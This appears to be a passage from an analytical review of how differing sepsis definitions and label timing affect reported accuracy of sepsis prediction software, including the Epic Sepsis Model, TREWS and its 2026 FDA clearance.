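Small changes in a definition can also matter more than the choice of model. In a 2024 study of intensive-care patients in Boston, researchers used Sepsis-3 throughout and varied only when sepsis was considered to begin: at the rise in the SOFA score, at the first suspicion of infection, or at whichever came earlier. For each version, they trained a model built from decision trees, a neural network, and a Cox model, the type used in TREWScore. Switching models changed the AUC by 1% to 5%, while switching the onset time changed it by up to 6%. The best model had a lower AUC on the onset time that was hardest to predict than the worst model had on the easiest.

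Much of the difference between versions came from which patients stayed in the study. The researchers excluded patients who became septic within four hours of entering intensive care, and using the earlier of the two times as the onset of sepsis excluded more of them. When they applied the strictest exclusions to the other versions too, the differences shrank. The decision trees did best and the Cox model worst under every version, which suggests that comparing AUCs from different papers is riskier than comparing models within one.

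A larger test used the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic supplies with its hospital record system. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and evaluated the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. For the last two rows of the table, they set the alarm threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms.

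| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits labelled septic | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The hospitals had trained this version on Sepsis-3 labels, but its AUC was higher under SEP-1. Its positive predictive value was highest under Sepsis-3, helped by the larger number of cases there.

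The overall AUCs are also inflated, because about two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from septic patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC fell to 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and 0.69 under ASE. Among the patients who went home, Sepsis-3 labelled 374 as septic and ASE labelled only 6. This difference supports one explanation for the wide gaps between rules in the 2019 Maryland comparison.

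### Labels that come too late

Most of the published criticism of the Epic model concerns version 1, and much of it is about timing. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined the model's scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They counted a patient as septic if the stay met either the CDC criteria or criteria based on SEP-1. They then limited the test to earlier and earlier predictions.

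| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment meant orders for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. The AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, when only predictions made before a blood culture order were counted.

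Writers have sometimes misreported these figures. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, gives them as 87%, 63% and 53% and describes the first as the share of cases in which the model identified high-risk patients. All three are AUCs, and the middle one is 0.62. The sensitivity column gives the share of septic patients that the model found.

In 85% of the septic stays, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A model that uses such orders can therefore appear to predict sepsis when its output only reflects a doctor's existing suspicion. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". The labels make this worse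 because ASE and Sepsis-3 identify infection partly by cultures and antibiotics, so a model that uses antibiotic orders already has part of the information that determines the label. Some of the fall in the table may instead be due to the hospital having less data on each patient at the earlier times.

The time window used to grade alerts also affects their measured accuracy. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and sepsis occurred in 2,253 of these (31%). When the researchers counted an alert as correct only if sepsis occurred within six hours, the positive predictive value was 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

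Even a correct prediction of when a patient will meet the criteria may come too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A hospital that treated patients when a model predicted onset within the next four hours would still act about three hours later than these clinicians recommended. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey can't show how many patients without it these clinicians would have treated early.

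Even an accurate "sepsis" label can have an onset time that is hours too late for treatment, which is a separate problem from the one ESP was designed to solve.

Version 2 of the Epic model does better on timing. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 visits at four health systems, using Sepsis-3 labels. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they moved the cut-off for predictions back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues also found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they used only predictions made before culture or antibiotic orders. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first lactate order. This exception is important because lactate was the most common first sign of treatment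 in the Michigan study of version 1.

Better labels may have contributed to the improvement. Wong and colleagues suggest that using antibiotics as predictors and "nonclinical outcome labels" hurt version 1's performance. But Epic also changed the type of model and let hospitals tune it on their own patients, so these studies can't isolate the effect of the labels. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that found 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

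### Whether one definition would help

A single definition would make published results easier to compare. Angus, Seymour and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for the Development and Interpretation of Different Sepsis Definitions*, argue that the right criteria depend on their purpose, which may be clinical care, research, surveillance, or quality improvement and audit. They propose judging criteria on six qualities:

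- reliability, meaning that the criteria give stable results across raters, times and places
- content validity, or whether they look sensible on their face
- construct validity, or whether they measure what they are supposed to measure
- criterion validity, or how they compare with existing standards
- the burden of measurement, including cost and safety
- timeliness, or whether the result is available when doctors must decide

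How much each quality matters depends on the purpose. ASE's requirement of four days of antibiotics is reasonable for counting past cases but useless to a doctor deciding whether to start treatment. Christopher Seymour, who led the data analysis behind Sepsis-3, and Chanu Rhee, whose criteria led to ASE, co-wrote the framework with others, including Tiffany Osborn, who later worked with Henry and Saria on the 2019 ESP study.

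Labels for an early warning system share features of two of the four purposes, surveillance and clinical care. As in surveillance, developers make the labels afterwards from the complete record, so they can wait four days. But the model's output is for clinical care, so the labels also need an onset time that is useful for treatment. This is a good reason not to adopt a surveillance rule unchanged. It does not weaken Saria and Henry's main complaint, because calling stable kidney disease sepsis is a mistake for any of the four purposes.

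Researchers can also avoid the disagreement by starting without a definition of sepsis. In *Unsupervised clustering for sepsis identification in large-scale patient data*, Li, Riazi and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to sort 3,660 intensive-care patients in Calgary, Canada, into groups with similar records, without labelling which patients had sepsis. They condensed 592 variables, including diagnoses, medications and test results from the whole stay, into 55 combined measurements. They tried eight algorithms, and the best produced 48 groups.

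They then checked the groups against ASE. In 11 groups, at least half of the patients met ASE. These groups held 22.4% of all patients but 77.8% of the ASE cases. Results were similar in 3,012 patients from the following year. So the records contain a pattern that resembles sepsis as ASE defines it, although more than a fifth of the ASE cases fell into other groups.

The 11 groups also included 209 patients who did not meet ASE, and about a third of them qualified once the researchers loosened its thresholds. These may be milder cases that ASE misses or patients with other illnesses whose records look similar, and the comparison with ASE can't show which. The data reflect doctors' decisions about whom to test and treat, so the method still depends on clinical suspicion even without the labels. Two intensive-care specialists also had to examine the 48 groups and decide what kind of patient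 each contained.

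## 2022 to 2026: hospital use and physician-checked labels

TREWS, the successor to the 2015 shock model, went live in the emergency department of a 285-bed community hospital in November 2017 and on the hospital's other wards the following March. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, describe a model trained on five years of records from three hospitals. They write that it reduces false alerts by accounting for "confounding comorbidities", citing the 2019 ESP paper.

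Training labels that discount kidney disease would lead the model to give a kidney patient's high creatinine less weight. How much this helped is unknown, because Henry and colleagues don't compare TREWS with a version trained on other labels. Their closest comparison is with the hospital's previous alert, which fired when a patient met two SIRS criteria and had one of SEP-1's signs of organ dysfunction. They had no records of the old alerts, so they cite figures from other hospitals, where fewer than 20% of patients with a similar alert had sepsis.

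TREWScore often gave its warning before any organ dysfunction, but TREWS gave less advance warning. Clinicians at the community hospital wanted alerts they could check against the patient's condition, so the developers made TREWS alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. ESP also requires such a sign, which makes an alert and an ESP label more likely to coincide.

### Two years of alerts

Nature Medicine published a revised version of the 2021 TREWS paper in July 2022, with a companion paper on patient outcomes. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters (visits or stays) and issued 31,591 alerts. The sepsis labels came from ESP. The American Medical Association reports 9,805 sepsis cases, the same total as in the 2021 version. TREWS alerted on 82% of them, or about 8,040.

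Wrong "sepsis" labels probably didn't inflate that 82% by much. Going by the 2019 chart review, about 7,750 of the 9,805 labeled cases were truly sepsis. Even if TREWS alerted on every mislabeled case, it still found about 5,980 of the true ones, or 77%. Septic patients whom ESP missed are a bigger worry, because the calculation leaves them out.

Each alert prompted a clinician to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Henry and colleagues note that most such systems get responses to only 6% to 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff.

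A clinician's confirmation of an alert is some evidence of sepsis, because the clinician can examine the patient and much of what doctors notice never reaches the record. Clinicians also declined to confirm most of the alerts they evaluated, so they weren't simply agreeing with the software.

But the doctors answered after seeing the alert, on a page that listed the patient's measurements and starred those that most affected the model's output. An undecided doctor may lean toward the diagnosis on the screen. In interviews with 20 clinicians at the community hospital, physicians said they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with an alert. This is weak evidence that the alerts didn't sway them, since people often don't know what has influenced them. One clinician expected many colleagues to "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do". A doctor tired of false alarms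 can also dismiss a correct alert, which would bias the answers in the other direction.

Clinicians answered only for patients with an alert, so their answers show that they found the alerts worth answering, but not how many cases TREWS missed. Measuring accuracy requires someone who has not seen the alert to judge each case.

### Prompt and late responses

The companion paper, by Adams and colleagues, covered more than 764,000 encounters at five hospitals, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. It compared septic patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alerts were not. Healthcare Dive reports that the first group had fewer deaths in hospital, less organ failure and shorter stays. Bayesian Health puts the reduction in deaths at 18%.

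All of these patients had alerts, so the comparison can't show what TREWS added to ordinary care. Cyrus Shariat, an intensive-care physician in California, made this objection in a 2022 Popular Science article, *Sepsis sneaks up on thousands Americans every year*. In his view, the study shows only that the system is "more effective if someone responds to it". Mirugwe calls the study a trial, but it didn't randomly assign patients to get alerts.

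Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly. Sepsis is easy to confirm in a patient with textbook pneumonia, but it takes longer in one with heart failure, cirrhosis and a vague fever, who may also be more likely to die regardless of treatment. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but only using what the records contained. Antibiotics also came 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed alerts promptly. Earlier antibiotics are a plausible way for TREWS to save lives, though doctors would be expected to order them at about the time they confirm sepsis.

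Wrong labels can produce the same kind of gap. In an invented example, 1,000 patients are labeled as having sepsis, but 200 of them actually have another serious illness. However fast anyone responds, 15% of the septic patients and 25% of the others die. Clinicians promptly confirm 500 of the 800 septic patients but only 20 of the other 200, because they rightly doubt that those patients have sepsis.

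| | Septic | Other illness | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 500 | 20 | 80 | 15.4% |
| Not confirmed in that time | 300 | 180 | 90 | 18.8% |

The death rate is 18% lower in the prompt group, even though responding promptly had no effect. The example's numbers were chosen to match the published figure, and adjusting for severity would remove some of the difference. If the mislabelled patients were less ill than the septic ones, the same error would hide a real benefit.

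Saria told Popular Science that safety concerns would have made randomization difficult. Shariat agreed, but said the lack of randomization "makes the data less rigorous". Randomizing the order in which hospitals switched TREWS on might have eased the safety concerns, since every hospital would eventually have got it.

### The 2026 validation study

On April 30, 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which CIDRAP identifies as TREWS. The summary that the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter, and that the company submitted, describes a validation study of 7,732 encounters by 7,298 adults at four hospitals. The study labelled them in stages:

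1. A program cleared encounters with no signs of infection and sepsis-related organ dysfunction, using criteria that infectious disease physicians had chosen in advance.
2. Physicians reviewed all the other encounters, without knowing the program's result, and decided whether the patient had sepsis and when it began.
3. Physicians also reviewed a portion of the cleared encounters, to check the program.

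ESP uses a program to decide both that a patient has sepsis and that a patient does not, whereas this program could only rule sepsis out. It would probably not rule it out for the invented kidney patient with pneumonia, because he has an infection and an abnormal creatinine. A physician would then decide whether the creatinine pointed to sepsis, a judgment that ESP's filters try to imitate. Checking cleared encounters is another improvement, because physicians in the 2019 review read only charts that ESP had flagged. The summary does not mention ESP, so the resemblance is no evidence that one method grew out of the other. Physician review would be impractical on the scale of the earlier evaluation, which covered 469,419 encounters.

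| | Count | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 | 79.4% | 74.2% to 84.6% |
| Other encounters never flagged | 6,715 of 7,499 | 89.5% | 88.8% to 90.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 | 11.7% | 10.0% to 13.2% |

The summary calls the first two results positive and negative percent agreement. These are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but the terms don't imply that the reference standard is correct.

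The study's preset criteria required the lower end of the interval to exceed 80% for both. The device met this requirement for encounters without sepsis but not for those with sepsis, where the lower end was 74.2% and the central estimate was also below 80%. To meet it, the device would have needed to flag about 198 of the 233 septic encounters, 13 more than it did.

The window extends 24 hours before and after onset, so a first flag 20 hours after onset counts as a success. A patient flagged only once, 30 hours before onset, counts as a miss. The 79.4% is therefore not the share of patients the device flagged early. According to CIDRAP, the system can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, but the validation did not test that claim.

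### Cases the program may have cleared

The summary omits how many encounters the program cleared, how many of these the physicians checked, and what they found. It is also unclear whether a patient with signs of infection but no organ dysfunction, or the reverse, would have counted as "clearly negative".

These details matter because so few encounters were septic. Suppose the program wrongly counted 20 septic patients as non-septic, about one in 375 of the encounters in that group. If the device flagged none of them, its sensitivity would fall from 79.4% to 185/253, or 73%. Sensitivity would stay the same only if the device flagged these patients as often as the others. That seems unlikely, because any software would have difficulty identifying a patient whose record shows few signs of sepsis.

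A small check could easily miss an error of this size. If the program had cleared 6,000 encounters, and physicians had read 300 of them and found no sepsis, up to about 1% of the cleared patients, or 60 people, could still have been septic. If the device flagged none of those 60, its sensitivity would be 63%. If physicians had instead read 3,000 charts and found no sepsis, at most about six cleared patients could have been septic. The number of charts physicians actually read is therefore one of the more useful figures Bayesian Health could publish.

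Physicians' judgments also contain errors. The summary does not report how many physicians read each chart, how often they agreed or which definition of sepsis they applied.

The device's performance did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or ethnicity. The summary includes no results by chronic illness, although by Saria and Henry's argument the device should have the most trouble with chronically ill patients. If 27% of the septic patients had kidney disease, as in Rhee's national study, that would be about 63 patients. An estimate from a group that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but it could still reveal a large failure.

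Bayesian Health states that it has not validated the device for patients within 90 minutes of surgery or for trauma patients who are not yet stable, whose conditions can resemble sepsis.

### Why the two sets of results don't line up

The 2022 and 2026 studies measured different things, so comparing 82% with 79.4% doesn't show that the system held up under stricter labels, and comparing 38% with 11.7% doesn't show that it got much worse.

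| | TREWS evaluation, 2022 | Validation study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Five, in one health system | Four, at three sites |
| Who decided which patients were septic | ESP | A program, then physicians |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Septic patients found | 82% | 79.4% |
| Correct warnings | 38% of evaluated alerts | 11.7% of all flags |
| Who decided whether a warning was correct | A clinician who had seen the alert | A program, then physicians, with a 24-hour limit |

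The 82% also comes from hospitals where clinicians were acting on the alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are signs of suspected infection in the record. TREWS may therefore have helped create some of the labels that counted in its favor. Early treatment can also count against TREWS by preventing the organ dysfunction that ESP requires.

Much of the gap in the share of correct warnings comes from how alerts were counted. The 2026 study counted every flag separately, and one patient could have several. Counted by encounter, the device flagged 185 septic patients at the right time and 784 patients without sepsis, so about 19% of the flagged patients were true cases. The 38% would drop to about 34% if every unanswered alert were wrong. About 25% of the 2022 alerts were correct when measured against ESP labels, assuming no more than one alert per encounter.

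The remaining difference, between 25% and 19%, could come from the 24-hour limit, the physicians' standards, the mix of patients or changes to the software since 2022.

### Clearance and Saria's account of validation

The FDA cleared the device as "substantially equivalent" to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which was already on the market. ImmunoScore also uses machine learning, so CIDRAP's headline overstates the new device's novelty. Bayesian Health makes the narrower claim that its device is the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. ImmunoScore gives a single prediction for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The new device monitors every adult patient throughout the stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

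The summary reports the missed criterion and bases the case for equivalence on "the totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags. About 3% of the patients had sepsis, a smaller share than among ImmunoScore's patients. After allowing for that difference, the FDA accepted the flags as equivalent.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If 20% of patients had sepsis and the device's two error rates stayed the same, about 65% of flagged patients would be true cases, instead of 19%. But those rates would probably change, because patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis are harder to tell apart. The summary also includes no accuracy figures for ImmunoScore, so readers can't check how close the two devices are. And lower prevalence doesn't explain why the device missed 48 of 233 septic patients, since sensitivity doesn't depend directly on how common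 sepsis is.

Saria told the press that the clearance resulted from more than a decade of research, peer-reviewed validation and hospital use. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive, she said years of validation had shown that the system fits into clinicians' work and helps them get ahead of a patient's decline. She added that clinical AI should be held to that standard.

Saria returned to the subject in August 2026 in *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, an episode of the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast. According to the producers, she argued that good performance on past records is only a starting point, and that whether a model reaches patients then depends on prospective validation, integration into clinical work, adoption by physicians, monitoring and financial sustainability.

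TREWS has better evidence than most sepsis software on several of these, especially adoption. The evidence for the reduction in deaths that Saria's company cites is weaker, and the FDA's summary contains no data on deaths.

Saria has a financial conflict of interest in this evidence. She is founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, and both she and Johns Hopkins are entitled to revenue from TREWS. She told Popular Science that internal and external reviews had managed the conflict, and that most of the 2022 authors had no financial stake. Shariat still wanted independent validation. The 2026 study only partly meets that request, because the FDA reviewed the results but the company submitted the study. The commercial stakes have since grown, as Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September that Medicare had approved a new technology add-on payment for the device.

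The company also plans to monitor the device's accuracy after clearance, both by encounter and by flag. Each hospital will need new sepsis labels for this monitoring. Generating them with a program will bring back the errors that physician review was meant to catch, but having physicians assign them requires continued paying for reviews.
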